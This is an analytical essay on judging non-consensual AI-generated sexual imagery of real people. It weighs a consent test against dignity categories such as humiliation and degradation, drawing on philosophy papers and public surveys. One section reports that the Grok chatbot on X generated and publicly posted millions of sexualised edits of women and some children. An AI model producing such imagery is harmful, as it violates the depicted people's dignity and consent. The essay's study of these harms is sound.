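# Humiliation, degradation, dehumanisation and instrumentalisation as categories for judging generated sexual and abusive imagery of real people

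## Generated images of real people, consent and the four categories

Generated sexual imagery is sexualised pictures or video of a real, identifiable person, made or altered with an AI model. The person depicted may be a singer, a politician, a teacher or a classmate, and is usually a woman or a girl. When she did not consent, researchers often call the result non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery, or NSII. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) lists at least six competing terms, with no agreed definition. The choice of term is partly a moral one. Activists object to the familiar phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" suggests a consent that nobody gave, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*.

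Laws and platforms mostly judge generated sexual and abusive images of real people by whether the person depicted agreed. Philosophers and lawyers who write about human dignity, meaning the equal standing each person has and the limits it puts on how others may treat them, also use the categories of humiliation, degradation, dehumanisation and instrumentalisation. These categories may sort generated images more precisely than the question of agreement can, but the literature they come from is older than image generators.

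### What people make

The face swap is the oldest of the current techniques. In December 2017, Reddit users began putting the faces of famous women onto the bodies of pornographic performers, and face swapping remained the main method until about 2022, according to *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026). A face swap uses images of two people, and the performer may never have agreed to it either.

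Nudification means altering a photograph of a clothed person so that they appear naked or nearly so. DeepNude, a 2019 app that did this, could not undress men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. Its successors need a few minutes and one photograph, which can come from a yearbook or a social media profile. The result need not be a nude. Qiwei and colleagues count attempts to remove a woman's hijab as part of the same abuse. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, found that many people ask for small changes, such as a shorter or more transparent garment, a different pose, a costume or a larger body part. Some of these edits would look harmless in a list of photo-editing features and become sexual only because of who they are done to and the order of the requests.

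A third technique creates new images of a person instead of altering an existing photograph. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, use the term "likeness generation" for a model's ability, after training on enough pictures of one person, to reproduce that person's features photorealistically in scenes that never took place. In practice, people fine-tune a finished image model, which means they continue its training on a handful of reference photos. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 such variants, most of them sexual, on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai. Civitai banned models of real people in April 2025, and users then copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

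Abusive generated material need not be sexual or visual. Goodyear (2026), in *Dignity and Deepfakes*, mentions students who made a deepfake of their principal shouting racist slurs. A language model can also write a sexual scene about a named colleague, or a page of abuse about her. Existing terms fit such text badly. Goodyear's definition of a deepfake covers image, video and audio, and the main relevant federal law in the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, concerns "intimate visual depictions". The four dignity categories also apply to text, since one can humiliate a person in prose.

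### When making became publishing

Producing an image and publishing it used to be separate acts. Fontana and colleagues break the older process into four steps. The maker found a capable tool, usually a nudifier app, a website or a fine-tuned model, then uploaded a photograph of the target, generated the image in private, and posted it on a separate, public channel. Each step took effort, and there was an interval between generating the image and making it public.

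Grok removed the interval between making an image and publishing it. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and since December 2024 it has worked inside the social platform X, where anyone can call on it in a public thread and get a reply there. On 24 December 2025 Musk encouraged people to try its new image-editing feature. Users used it on photographs of women and, in some cases, children. Over one nine-day span Grok generated roughly 4.4 million images, nearly half of them containing sexualised imagery of women, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026). The original photograph is often already on X, or the user attaches it to the request. Grok posts the edited picture publicly, so the user makes no separate decision to publish it.

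Goodyear holds that making a deepfake already takes away the depicted person's control over her own image, but that dissemination causes most of the harm. Bariach and colleagues also distinguish the harm of generating a likeness from the harm of distributing it. The distinction is easy to apply to a nudifier app, because a man who undresses a colleague on his laptop and tells nobody has generated an image but not distributed it. When the image is generated as a public reply, generating it also distributes it. If the photograph came from the woman's own post, the altered version can appear directly beneath it, where her followers can see it.

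People can still make these images privately, though. A 2026 report that Ding and colleagues cite found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman in a photograph or put her in minimal clothing, with 705 million downloads in total. Any way of judging this material has to cover both images seen by thousands of strangers and images seen only by their makers.

### The consent test

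The consent test is the rule that making or sharing such material is wrong when the person depicted did not agree to it. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) on the Grok case defines sexual deepfakes in just this way, by the absence of consent, and mentions humiliation and the violation of dignity among the effects. The test has a real advantage over the older worry about fakery. Qiwei and colleagues set two distinctions at right angles: an image may be authentic or synthetic, and the person in it may or may not have consented. Consensual pornography is authentic and acceptable, while a nude self-portrait made with AI is synthetic and also acceptable. Take consent away and both become abuse. A label reading "made with AI" therefore does nothing for the woman in the picture. *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* adds a step that the test needs if it is to reach fabricated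 scenes: creating a sexual image requires its own act of consent, separate from any consent to the sexual acts it shows. No such act took place, and the objection stands all the same. (Where the person depicted is a child there is no question to ask, since children cannot consent.)

Some writers already use the word "dignity" for what the test protects. Qiwei and colleagues, for example, distinguish harm to a deceived viewer from harm to the dignity of the person shown, which they say occurs when someone's likeness is used in ways they did not consent to. This definition reduces dignity to consent, so it provides no way to distinguish a bikini edit from a scene of sexual violence if the woman refused both. Anyone who thinks the two images wrong her in different ways needs more than one category to describe those wrongs.

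### Four categories and a method

Humiliation is treatment that gives a person good reason to think their self-respect has been injured. Degradation is treatment that lowers a person below the equal rank owed to every human being. Dehumanisation is seeing, showing or treating a person as less than human, whether as an animal or a thing. Instrumentalisation is using a person merely as a means to someone else's end.

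The four categories appear together in *Humiliation, Degradation, Dehumanization*, a volume of philosophy and law edited by Kaufmann, Kuch and colleagues (2011). Its editors had grown impatient with philosophical debates in which one camp treated dignity as the foundation of all morality and another dismissed it as useless or even dangerous. Both camps drew their examples from bioethics and began from abstractions such as the sanctity of life or the capacity for reason. The editors proposed a "negative approach" that begins with a close study of acts people already describe as violations of dignity, in order to see what any theory of dignity would have to explain. They credit the idea to the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who held that we learn most about dignity by looking at how people violate it.

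In the chapter that follows the introduction, the philosopher Ralf Stoecker shows why dignity is hard to define. He traces the modern idea to four sources that are hard to reconcile: the Roman notion of conduct that befits a social rank, the biblical claim that God made human beings in his own image, Kant's distinction between things, which have a price, and persons, who do not, and the declarations and constitutions written after 1945, which feature dignity prominently but barely explain it. He opens the chapter with an example rather than a definition. Someone whose job includes washing a man comes to hate him, and takes revenge by wiping his face with the cloth meant for his genitals. The man is not injured and may never find out, yet most readers will see at once that he has been wronged. This negative approach is appealing for judging generated images because people recognised the wrong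 in a nudified photograph of a schoolgirl without first settling what dignity is.

The method may be circular, because identifying an act as a violation of dignity, rather than as cruelty or theft, seems to require some prior idea of dignity. The editors grant that studying cases is not enough and that a full theory must also give the grounds of dignity. They included a chapter by Marcus Düwell that is very critical of their method, and did not resolve the dispute. The problem is less pressing for sorting images than for a theory of human rights, since a category can be useful before people agree on what ultimately justifies it. But anything unclear about dignity will also be unclear in the categories.

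The book's contributors work with different conceptions of dignity, so it does not offer "a unified picture", and the editors do not believe that a unitary theory can be derived from it. They describe the studies as raw material for other people's theories, and not as the only way to understand these violations. The list of categories is also open, since the editors refer in the introduction to general forms "such as" humiliation, degradation or dehumanisation. Instrumentalisation appears in neither that list nor the book's title, and is one of the four because of Kaufmann's chapter on what it means to use a person.

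The categories also overlap. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* treats instrumentalisation as one kind of degrading treatment, on the ground that using a human being degrades them to the status of a thing. If that is right, every instrumentalising image is also degrading, and anyone who wants to assign an image to a single category has to choose the one that best explains what is wrong in that case.

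The book examines torture, rape, social exclusion, poverty and exploited or bonded labour. It came out in October 2010, seven years before the first face swaps on Reddit. Using its categories to sort generated sexual imagery is an application of this literature, not an established standard.

### Neighbouring schemes

Repeated searches of arXiv, PubMed and the web up to December 2026, including one in German, found no published scheme that applies all four categories to generated imagery. Some published work comes close. Goodyear names three dignitary harms of deepfakes: loss of control over one's self-presentation, damage to reputation, and ostracism and shame. *Hijab Pornography*, a content analysis of internet videos, applies two of the four categories to filmed performers. It divides objectification into instrumentality, the use of someone's body parts for another person's sexual pleasure,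 and dehumanisation, a focus on body parts that denies the person feelings and thoughts. *T-HITL Effectively Addresses Problematic Associations in Image Generation* (2024) deals with image generators and has a category for dehumanisation, chiefly the depiction of people as animals, but it covers social groups rather than identifiable people.

The most developed scheme for generated likenesses, by Bariach and colleagues, sorts them by the type of harm that results, regardless of the technique used. Its seven groups are reputational harm, sexual harm, child abuse imagery, security harm, representational harm, misinformation and illocutionary harm. (In the philosophy of language, an illocutionary act is what a speaker does in saying something, such as promising or threatening.) A fake nude of a politician might fall under sexual harm, reputational harm and misinformation together. The dignity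 categories instead describe how the maker treats the person, rather than what she loses as a result. If only the maker ever sees an image, it does not damage the person's reputation, but he may still have used her merely as a means.

So the two kinds of scheme don't really compete, and the usefulness of the four categories depends on what they are used for. Research on abusive text has used dignity words in three ways. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) quotes a coding rule under which offensive language violates human dignity only if it makes a degrading comparison that ranks a group as less than others, so the concept works as a threshold that a comment either crosses or doesn't. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reproduces a questionnaire with separate items on whether a comment is insulting, humiliating or dehumanising and whether it calls a group inferior, so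 several can apply to one comment. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) places dehumanisation on a scale of severity, below support for violence and support for genocide. All three papers concern groups, but the same uses apply to images of individuals.

Humiliation, degradation, dehumanisation and instrumentalisation could be used to decide whether a generated image wrongs the person it shows, what kind of wrong it does her, or how grave that wrong is. If they decide whether she is wronged, they must sometimes give a different result from the consent test, by condemning an image she agreed to or clearing one she did not agree to; otherwise they add nothing to it. If they identify the kind of wrong, they must be distinct enough that two careful people looking at the same image would usually choose the same category. If they measure gravity, they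 must be ranked, and the 2011 introduction does not rank them. It gives no reason to think that showing a woman as an animal is worse, or less bad, than using her face as material for a stranger's arousal.

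## What a consent test decides and what it leaves open

The more cases a consent test can settle alone, the less humiliation, degradation and the other categories are needed. Asking whether someone agreed means asking who has to agree, to which act, on what terms, and whether they can change their mind.

### Who agrees, and to what

A consent test requires the agreement of the person depicted. For a face swap, Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, also require the agreement of the performers in the original footage, and they describe material that meets both conditions as rare. Under their test, a woman who puts her own face on a performer's body would still need the performer's consent.

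Nobody can consent to a pornographic image on behalf of the person it depicts. In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, the philosopher Claire Benn points out that a nominated proxy may approve surgery for an unconscious patient but may not approve a pornographic image of her. Likewise, parents can authorise an invasive operation on their child but not a pornographic image of the child.

Consent also applies to particular acts, and a generated image involves at least four: taking the source photograph, altering it, keeping the result and sharing it. Someone who poses for a graduation portrait has agreed only to the taking. Under the definition that Fontana and colleagues use, missing consent to either the making or the sharing is enough for an image to count as NSII. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), an interview study, describes a participant who had used an app to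 make kissing and hugging videos with her boyfriend while they were together. After they separated and she married, he sent the videos to her husband, though she had agreed only to their making.

People also consent on particular terms. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, observes that a woman may let her partner see an intimate picture without letting the internet see it. Most people who upload a photograph to a social platform have clicked "accept" on conditions that give the company rights over it, and one could argue that they have agreed to any later use. Benn replies that such clicks fail the conditions of almost any robust theory of consent, because people don't understand what they are accepting and often cannot do without the service. She adds, more tentatively, that nobody can give unlimited consent to sexual images.

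Withdrawn consent is harder to judge because making an image happens once, while keeping and showing it continue. A later change of mind does not make the original act forbidden, but the person depicted can end her permission to keep or show the image. A former partner who then ignores her request to delete it is acting without consent. This may help her little in practice. The Bangladeshi participants stressed how difficult it is to undo content that someone once made for fun. A woman who lets her partner fine-tune a model on her photographs has also agreed to a means of producing images she has not seen. If Benn is right about blank cheques, that agreement does not cover the images.

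### Benn's argument

Benn asks what complaint the person depicted has against someone who merely makes the image. She is sympathetic to arguments about the effect of pornography on viewers, or on women as a group, but sets them aside because they do not explain why the woman depicted has a complaint of her own.

Benn begins by separating the ethics of an act from the ethics of picturing it. Giving evidence in court is permissible, but photographing a witness there is illegal in the United Kingdom. War crimes are impermissible, but photographing them is often right. Because an act and an image of it can differ in this way, Benn asks for separate consent to the image. Her example is a hidden camera in a holiday flat, where the guests' sex was unobjectionable but the recording was not. A critic can object that the camera intrudes on something private, whereas a fabricated image exposes nothing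 real. Benn grants that a fabricated image involves no intrusion, but replies that privacy rests on consent anyway, because a loss of privacy violates someone only if they did not allow it. This shows that consent matters where there is privacy to lose, but not quite that it matters where there is none, which the rest of the argument has to show.

Benn argues that a fabricated image can still be "of" a woman in either of two ways. It may look like her, or it may have a material connection to her because it derives from a photograph, which is a trace of light from the person in front of the lens. Resemblance alone is not enough. In Hilary Putnam's example, an ant leaves a trail in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill, but the ant has not depicted him. A material connection can exist even when nobody could recognise the woman, as in a blurred or headless nude. But too many people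 have a causal connection to a picture, including the photographer and a passer-by whose handprint in wet paint ends up in a pornographic image. Benn calls these "thorny issues" and leaves them partly open, saying that a person's claim grows stronger as the image resembles them more. This uncertainty seldom matters for pictures, since people usually make generated sexual imagery to be recognisable. It does matter for text, because a written sexual scene about a named colleague contains neither her likeness nor a trace of her photograph, though it is plainly about her.

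Benn then argues that the connection survives alteration. Victorian portrait studios routinely removed wrinkles and slimmed waists, and phones now apply filters before anyone has taken a picture, so there is no sharp line between photographs and doctored images at which the need for consent could lapse. But two things can differ a great deal without a sharp line between them. Benn concedes that if one pixel of your photograph supplies the skin colour for a sex scene, the link is perhaps too weak to require your consent, and she leaves the exact boundary to later research. A nudified photograph is well within that boundary. An image from a fine-tuned model may contain no part of any photograph, so the case for requiring consent has to rest mostly on resemblance.

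Finally, Benn claims that a non-sexual photograph can become pornography through what someone adds to it or where they put it. She uses the philosopher Michael Rea's definition, on which material is pornography when it is reasonable to expect most of its intended audience to treat it as such. On this definition, a nude of Marilyn Monroe that was not pornography in *Life* would be pornography in *Hustler*. Putting a woman's face into a sex film changes the expected use in the same way, so Benn concludes that the maker needs the woman's consent and wrongs her by going ahead without it.

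Rea's definition of pornography makes the need for consent depend on the audience. Suppose boys edit a photo of a classmate to show her in a bikini, purely to ridicule her body, and none of them finds it arousing. On Rea's definition the image may not be pornography, in which case Benn's argument, as it stands, gives the girl no claim. Benn allows that other uses of an image may need consent, such as advertising, illustrating a story about obesity and fabricating political speeches, but does not say what these have in common.

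She also treats consent as necessary but does not claim that it is sufficient. In an earlier draft of *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, she notes that pornography might still be impermissible when everyone depicted has agreed to it, if it harms other people or sexualises inequality.

### Kirkpatrick's argument

James Ravi Kirkpatrick starts from a case by Carl Öhman. A man makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman from photographs she put online, using technology that guarantees no one else will ever learn of it. Kirkpatrick thinks he wrongs her. Someone who disagrees can compare the file to a sexual fantasy, which wrongs nobody, and Kirkpatrick cites the philosophers Story and Jenkins, who doubt that a person who keeps such a file to himself does anything inherently wrong. He answers that a deepfake, unlike a fantasy, is an object outside the man's head, built from her data. He admits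 that this leaves "a genuine intuition stalemate" and offers his account to those who already think the act wrong.

If making the secret video is wrong, harm does not seem to be the reason, because the case rules out distress, gossip and damage to the woman's career. Öhman's explanation is the role of pornography in the oppression of women. Kirkpatrick accepts that this explains much of the severity, but he thinks the same video of a rich, white, heterosexual man would wrong him too. Explanations based on privacy or social identity need somebody to see the image. Kirkpatrick adds a case in which someone re-enacts a pornographic actor's scene frame by frame with a body double and puts the actor's face on it. The actor performed the original acts and agreed to the public seeing them, but Kirkpatrick holds that the copy still wrongs him. The weak point is the meaning of "harm", since it may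 be bad for a person to exist as a sexual object in a stranger's file even if she never knows. Kirkpatrick excludes this by tying harm to effects on welfare, and the claim that harm does not explain the wrong depends heavily on that choice.

Kirkpatrick argues that the remaining issue is authority. Following the philosopher David Owens, he holds that people have an interest in deciding what others may do, apart from any interest in how things turn out. A trespasser wrongs the owner even if he breaks nothing, and a creditor who forges a cheque for exactly the sum owed wrongs the debtor by bypassing her power to make the payment. The maker of a deepfake likewise takes over a person's standing to be the author of her own acts. The comparison with forgery is strained for a file that nobody else will open, since a cheque purports to do something in the signer's name and the hidden file does not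 purport to do anything. Kirkpatrick says that the forger wrongs the debtor even if the forger dies before cashing the cheque. I doubt many readers who reject the case of the secret video will find this one more persuasive.

Giving people authority over their own image could easily forbid too much. People show a stranger's photograph to a hairdresser, paint celebrities, caricature politicians and fantasise over yearbook pictures, all without permission. Kirkpatrick replies by distinguishing depiction from simulation. A painter or cartoonist interprets the subject through their own skill, while deepfake software uses the subject's face and voice as raw material for a new performance. Adding a watermark does not remove the wrong, because the wrong does not depend on deceiving viewers.

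The drawback is that the judgement depends on the tool used to make the image. On this view, an artist who paints a lifelike picture of a colleague's rape and hangs it in the office does not violate her authority, while a student who runs a friend's face through a comic ageing filter without asking apparently violates the friend's authority. Kirkpatrick can say that the painter harms the colleague. But the colleague would have a complaint even if he had kept the painting at home, or at least it is hard to see why her complaint would be weaker than that of the woman in Öhman's case.

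Kirkpatrick's view covers non-sexual fakes, which Benn's argument covers only by extension, and it gives consent more power. On his account, a person can consent to a deepfake even when it will harm her, and if she does, the maker does not wrong her. Whether the same is true of an image that degrades her has to be settled under the category of degradation.

### The case for consent alone

The best reason to use consent as the only test is that it follows the view of the person who has to live with the image. Two nude pictures can be identical pixel for pixel even if one woman commissioned hers and the other does not know hers exists. Any category based only on what an image shows therefore leaves out the most important fact about it, which is whether the person shown consented.

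The test also covers private creation, and it does not require the person depicted to prove harm. In *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI. Three disclosed that they had intentionally made intimate images of real people without consent, and one justification the researchers heard was that this caused no harm. Even if that were true, the images would still fail the consent test.

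A consent test is comparatively simple to apply. A moderator has to find out who the image shows and whether that person agreed. Neither is always easy. Mink and colleagues point out that no technical specification determines when a generated figure counts as an identifiable person, and Benn notes that sometimes only people who know someone well could recognise her. But these are mostly questions of fact, unlike the question of whether an image is degrading.

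A consent test also doesn't require a moral judgement about sex. American obscenity law depends on whether the average person would find material prurient, offensive and without serious value, and officials have used it against people who wronged nobody. Mink and colleagues cite a US health agency's use of obscenity law to bar AIDS education material that might "promote, or encourage, homosexual activities". A rule against degrading images could be misused in the same way, with a moderator deciding that a woman's own kink is an affront to her dignity. A consent test leaves that judgement to her. It isn't wholly neutral, though, because it assumes that women can truly consent to appear in pornography. Some feminists denied this in the American disputes of the 1980s and 1990s, arguing that the depictions were inherently coercive, and their opponents called that view paternalistic.

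### Where yes or no is the wrong answer

A dead person can neither agree nor refuse. If a sexual image is wrong unless the person shown agreed to it, every sexual image of a dead woman is wrong, including one of a queen who died four centuries ago, but if it is wrong only when she refused, almost none are. Kirkpatrick accepts film studios "reviving" dead actors if they have the relevant permissions, but does not say whose permission counts once the actor is dead. An actor could give permission before death. If Benn is right that nobody can consent to a sexual image for someone else, an heir cannot give it afterwards, which seems right for a widow's photograph that a stranger has nudified. But the consent test does not explain who has a complaint, or why the complaint weakens over the centuries.

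A consent test always rejects sexual images of a child, because a child cannot consent. That verdict is right, but the missing consent cannot be all that is wrong with the images. Children cannot consent to a cartoon filter on a holiday snapshot either, and nobody objects when a parent allows one. A parent's permission does not make a sexual image acceptable, and the explanation has to come from the sexual use of the child rather than from consent. Age limits also suggest that consent is not the whole explanation. Benn notes that most Western countries set the limit at 16 for sexual acts and 18 for sexual images, so a 17-year-old may agree to the act but not to a picture of it.

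Someone who agreed to one image has not, strictly, agreed to a different one. Suppose a model licenses her likeness for a swimwear campaign set on a beach, and the agency either moves the scene to a swimming pool or sells her likeness for a scene of sexual violence. She accepted neither image. Most people would treat the pool as a minor breach, but a test that only sorts images into "consented" and "not consented" can separate it from the scene of sexual violence only by counting it as something she agreed to, which she may not have. A consent test therefore needs a standard for which departures matter, and that standard has to come from something other than the fact that she agreed.

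Conversely, a lack of consent does not separate harmful mockery from harmless mockery. The students who made their principal appear to shout racist slurs had no permission, but neither does someone who puts a colleague's face on a dancing elf for an office party without asking. A consent test for all altered images would condemn both, while one restricted to sexual images would cover neither. A participant in the Bangladeshi study described deepfakes as "almost like a weapon" for bullying and harassing people, and her objection was to the use of the image to target somebody.

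Political satire is made without its target's consent and would be worth little if it needed it. Kirkpatrick's distinction protects a hand-drawn caricature of a minister but apparently not the same joke made with an image generator. Public opinion may be close to his view. In YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images say Britons*, a survey taken after the Grok affair, 72% of Britons said AI tools should not be allowed to generate realistic images of public figures, and 59% of Americans said the same in YouGov's *AI Usage poll results* (2026). Neither question mentioned satire, so some respondents may have been thinking of fraud or fake news. Anyone who would permit a generated picture of a minister drowning in paperwork but forbid one of him naked needs a reason other than consent, because he consented to neither.

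### Gravity

A defender of the consent test can say that it is no defect if a bikini edit and a fabricated rape fail it equally. Stealing a pen and stealing a car are both theft, and the law of theft is still useful even though the gravity depends on what the thief took. That seems right, but it means that judging gravity requires a criterion besides consent. We can compare the pen and the car by price. To compare the two images, we have to say what the maker took from the woman or did to her, because her lack of consent is the same in both.

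Benn faces a version of this problem when she considers the objection that her argument treats deepfakes of adults and children alike. She compares rape, which is wrong for lack of consent whatever the victim's age, yet seems worse when the victim is a child. She suggests that adults have special obligations to children, who depend on them. This is plausible, but it adds a consideration beyond consent.

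People's judgements also depend on more than consent. Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, surveyed 315 people in the United States about 18 hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. The scenarios varied who made the deepfake, what it showed and why, but the respondent had not consented in any of them. The median share calling the act unacceptable was 89.54% for making the deepfake and about 94% for sharing it, but only 52.78% for seeking it out. Kirkpatrick, however, holds that a viewer takes part in the violation.

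The figure for making is high overall, but it varied widely between scenarios. When a partner made a deepfake of the respondent playing a sport, for entertainment, 32% called it unacceptable. For scenarios that showed a sexual act, the share was 82% or more. Consent was absent from every scenario, so it cannot explain the difference. Yet lack of consent was the reason respondents gave most often. They seem to have treated it as what makes the act wrong, while the content and the maker affected how many of them objected. Because the survey had no scenario in which the person agreed, it cannot show how much of the objection would disappear with consent. Its percentages also measure how many people object more than how serious they think the act is.

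Larger surveys find similar differences. In *‘It’s still abuse’*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) put scenarios to 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents condemned the practice strongly, but they judged content for personal use less harshly than content for distribution, and images of an intimate partner more harshly than images of a celebrity. Neither the partner nor the celebrity has consented, so the second difference must come from something else, perhaps the betrayal of trust.

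Britons object somewhat less to "undressed" images than to sexually explicit ones. In YouGov's British survey, 87% said AI companies should not be allowed to generate "undressed" images of adults, against 92% or more for sexually explicit images of adults without their consent. In the American poll, which defined "undressed" as underwear, lingerie or bikinis without nudity, 76% were against.

*Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. About a quarter accepted, or were neutral about, viewing, sharing, making or selling sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented. Although 92% agreed that such deepfakes are harmful, most thought other crimes, such as having a phone stolen, were more harmful. The researchers worry that victims who expect this reaction will not go to the police.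 Phone thieves and makers of these deepfakes both act without permission, so anyone who thinks the public has ranked the harms wrongly needs an argument based on something besides consent.

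## Whether a fabricated image can violate the person it shows

Humiliation, degradation, dehumanisation and instrumentalisation are all ways of treating a person. A man who nudifies a colleague's photograph in her absence appears to have done something only to a picture. Unless treating the picture is also a way of treating her, none of the four categories applies to generated sexual imagery, however ugly it is.

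A hypothetical case helps to test this. A man takes a colleague's portrait from their employer's website and makes a realistic picture of her in a sexual scene. The case has three versions, and she would have refused all of them. He publishes the image on a forum as though it were genuine, publishes it with the word "fake" printed across it, or keeps it hidden, so that nobody else ever sees it and she never learns that it exists.

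### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue that the image does not violate the colleague, because nobody touched her, filmed her or made her do anything, whereas torture and rape, the standard examples in the dignity literature, happen to someone's body. On this view the image can only mislead other people about her. The man has told a vivid lie, and slander is a familiar wrong that can be explained without a theory of dignity.

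If the wrong in a fabricated image is that it misleads viewers about the woman it shows, labelling it "fake" should remove the wrong, because viewers who believe the label won't think she took part in the scene. She may still find the image unpleasant, but people say many unpleasant things about each other without violating anyone.

That leaves the hidden image, which misleads nobody because nobody else sees it. Kirkpatrick borrows the case of the undiscoverable video from Carl Öhman, who calls the problem it raises "the pervert's dilemma". The dilemma is that three claims each look plausible but cannot all be true. The first is that making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong. The second is that having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally not wrong. The third is that there is no morally relevant difference between the deepfake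 and the fantasy if the maker cannot share the deepfake and the person depicted can never find out about it.

Öhman rejects the easy ways of distinguishing a deepfake from a fantasy. The extra work a deepfake may take doesn't explain the difference, because effort doesn't make a fantasy wrong and a deepfake made with one click would not be innocent. He also thinks that most of us would still object to a deepfake even if the file, as a material object, could not be shared, though he admits he has no data for this.

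Someone could accept the sceptic's conclusion about the hidden image and reject it for the other two, so the variants need separate treatment.

### Reaching a person through a picture

Story and Jenkins answer the point about the body without claiming that anything happened to it. They argue that a person has a right that others not tamper with her social identity, which is roughly who she is to the people she deals with. This right rests on her interest in managing her own relations with others. The colleague has let her manager know some things about her and her friends know others, and the man who posts the image deliberately changes what all of them have in mind when they meet her. Story and Jenkins call this a "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that it always counts against the act, although a weightier reason could outweigh it. They also deny that defamation always explains the wrong.

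This right could cover too much. Hobbyists have put Jim Carrey's face on the lead actor in a dull scene from a Spider-Man film, presumably without asking him, and nobody minds. Story and Jenkins reply that their principle covers only socially significant misrepresentations, and that this one is not significant. The reply is sensible, but it means someone has to judge which false pictures matter, and whether Carrey agreed doesn't help with that judgment.

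De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues that a deepfake is wrong chiefly when it portrays people in ways in which they would be unwilling to be portrayed. She does not think deepfakes are wrong as such, since similar software may give a voice back to people who have lost theirs to the nerve disease ALS. Part of her reason is Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. But she finds Kant insufficient because he identifies the person with the mind, and above all the will, which does not explain why faking a picture of someone's face should matter more than ignoring their wishes in any other way.

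De Ruiter fills the gap with the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that people are their bodies rather than having them. She also cites the medical debate about face transplants, in which surgeons described the face as central to our understanding of who we are. Other people meet us through our faces and voices, and we form our sense of ourselves partly through those meetings. Her evidence comes from women who found themselves in deepfake pornography. One described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!" It would be odd to feel this about a picture of a stranger's body unless she and everyone else already regarded the face in it as hers.

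This is a good answer to the claim that the man only did something to a picture. An ordinary insult also shows that the claim is inadequate. If a man spits on a colleague's photograph in front of her and the whole office, he has touched nobody and deceived nobody, yet few people would say he has done nothing to her. Publishing the fabricated image is at least as clear a case of doing something to the person it shows.

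Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe the wrong as "virtual domination", in which the maker invades a woman's autonomy by representing her in sexual encounters that she did not agree to and that never happened. They point out that people on the early Reddit forum requested videos of a particular actress in a particular act as casually as one orders pizza toppings. The requests named specific women, sometimes former girlfriends or acquaintances. Rini and Cohen take this as a sign that the users wanted power as well as sexual gratification, since someone who wanted only gratification would not have needed a particular woman's face.

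### Images made from several women

In the same article, Rini and Cohen ask whom a face swap depicts. The figure has one woman's face and another woman's body, so it cannot have a definite will. Its apparent willingness comes from the maker, much as a character's intentions come from a novelist. Rini and Cohen conclude that the picture wrongs both women, although a sceptic could say that it shows nobody and therefore wrongs nobody. They argue that the maker has treated both women as a supply of interchangeable parts, which makes a long-standing feminist complaint about pornography literally true.

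Story and Jenkins argue that the maker misrepresents the woman whose face he uses but not the performer, because she did perform those acts. The performer's complaint is closer to exploitation, since others profit from her work without paying her. Story and Jenkins add that people's social identity is tied much more closely to the face and voice than to the rest of the body.

Suppose, though, that the body comes from a stolen private nude and that nobody could recognise it. The woman in the stolen picture did not perform for anyone, and the composite does not change what anyone thinks of her, so the right to an untampered social identity gives her no grounds for complaint. But she plainly has a complaint, at least about the theft, and Rini and Cohen's account is better here because it can explain why that complaint extends to the composite. Their account explains less when a model generates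 the body from patterns in millions of photographs, because no particular woman supplied it. In that case the only person depicted is the one whose face people can recognise.

### Whether a label removes the wrong

Of the three accounts, de Ruiter's handles the labelled image most easily. She lists three things that bear on whether a deepfake is wrong: whether the person would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what the maker intended. Printing the word "fake" across the image addresses the deception, but the colleague is just as unwilling to appear in the scene. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, notes that a growing body of scholarship has come to the same view, and locates the central harm in making and circulating the images without consent.

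Story and Jenkins have more difficulty, because when viewers know the picture is false, it is not obvious that the man has tampered with who she is to them. Their answer relies on what they call phenomenal immediacy, which is greater the harder a representation is to doubt. Deepfake video has a great deal of it. They cite research on "belief perseverance", the tendency to hold on to a belief after it has been disproved, and the idea that experiences we have forgotten still shape how we behave towards people. A manager may know the image is fake and still think of it when the colleague walks into a meeting.

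That sounds right, but it is a claim about psychology. Story and Jenkins say that they found no studies testing it on memories formed by seeing something, and they presume that the same holds. If it turned out that viewers discounted a clearly labelled image completely, the wrong on their account would shrink to very little. (A label is also easy to crop out, though this is a reason to distrust labels rather than a reason to object to an image that keeps one.)

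Rini and Cohen describe a harm that does not depend on belief, which they call "illocutionary harm". It consists in illegitimately compelling someone to perform a speech act she does not want to perform. They illustrate it with a legend, which they consider almost certainly untrue, that Lyndon Johnson was losing a race in Texas and wanted his campaign to spread a sexual rumour about his opponent. No voter would believe the rumour, but Johnson wanted to make the man deny it. In the labelled variant, the colleague may have to explain the picture to her manager, warn her parents before someone else shows them, and ask the forum to take it down. She has lost the choice of whether to discuss it, even though everyone believes her.

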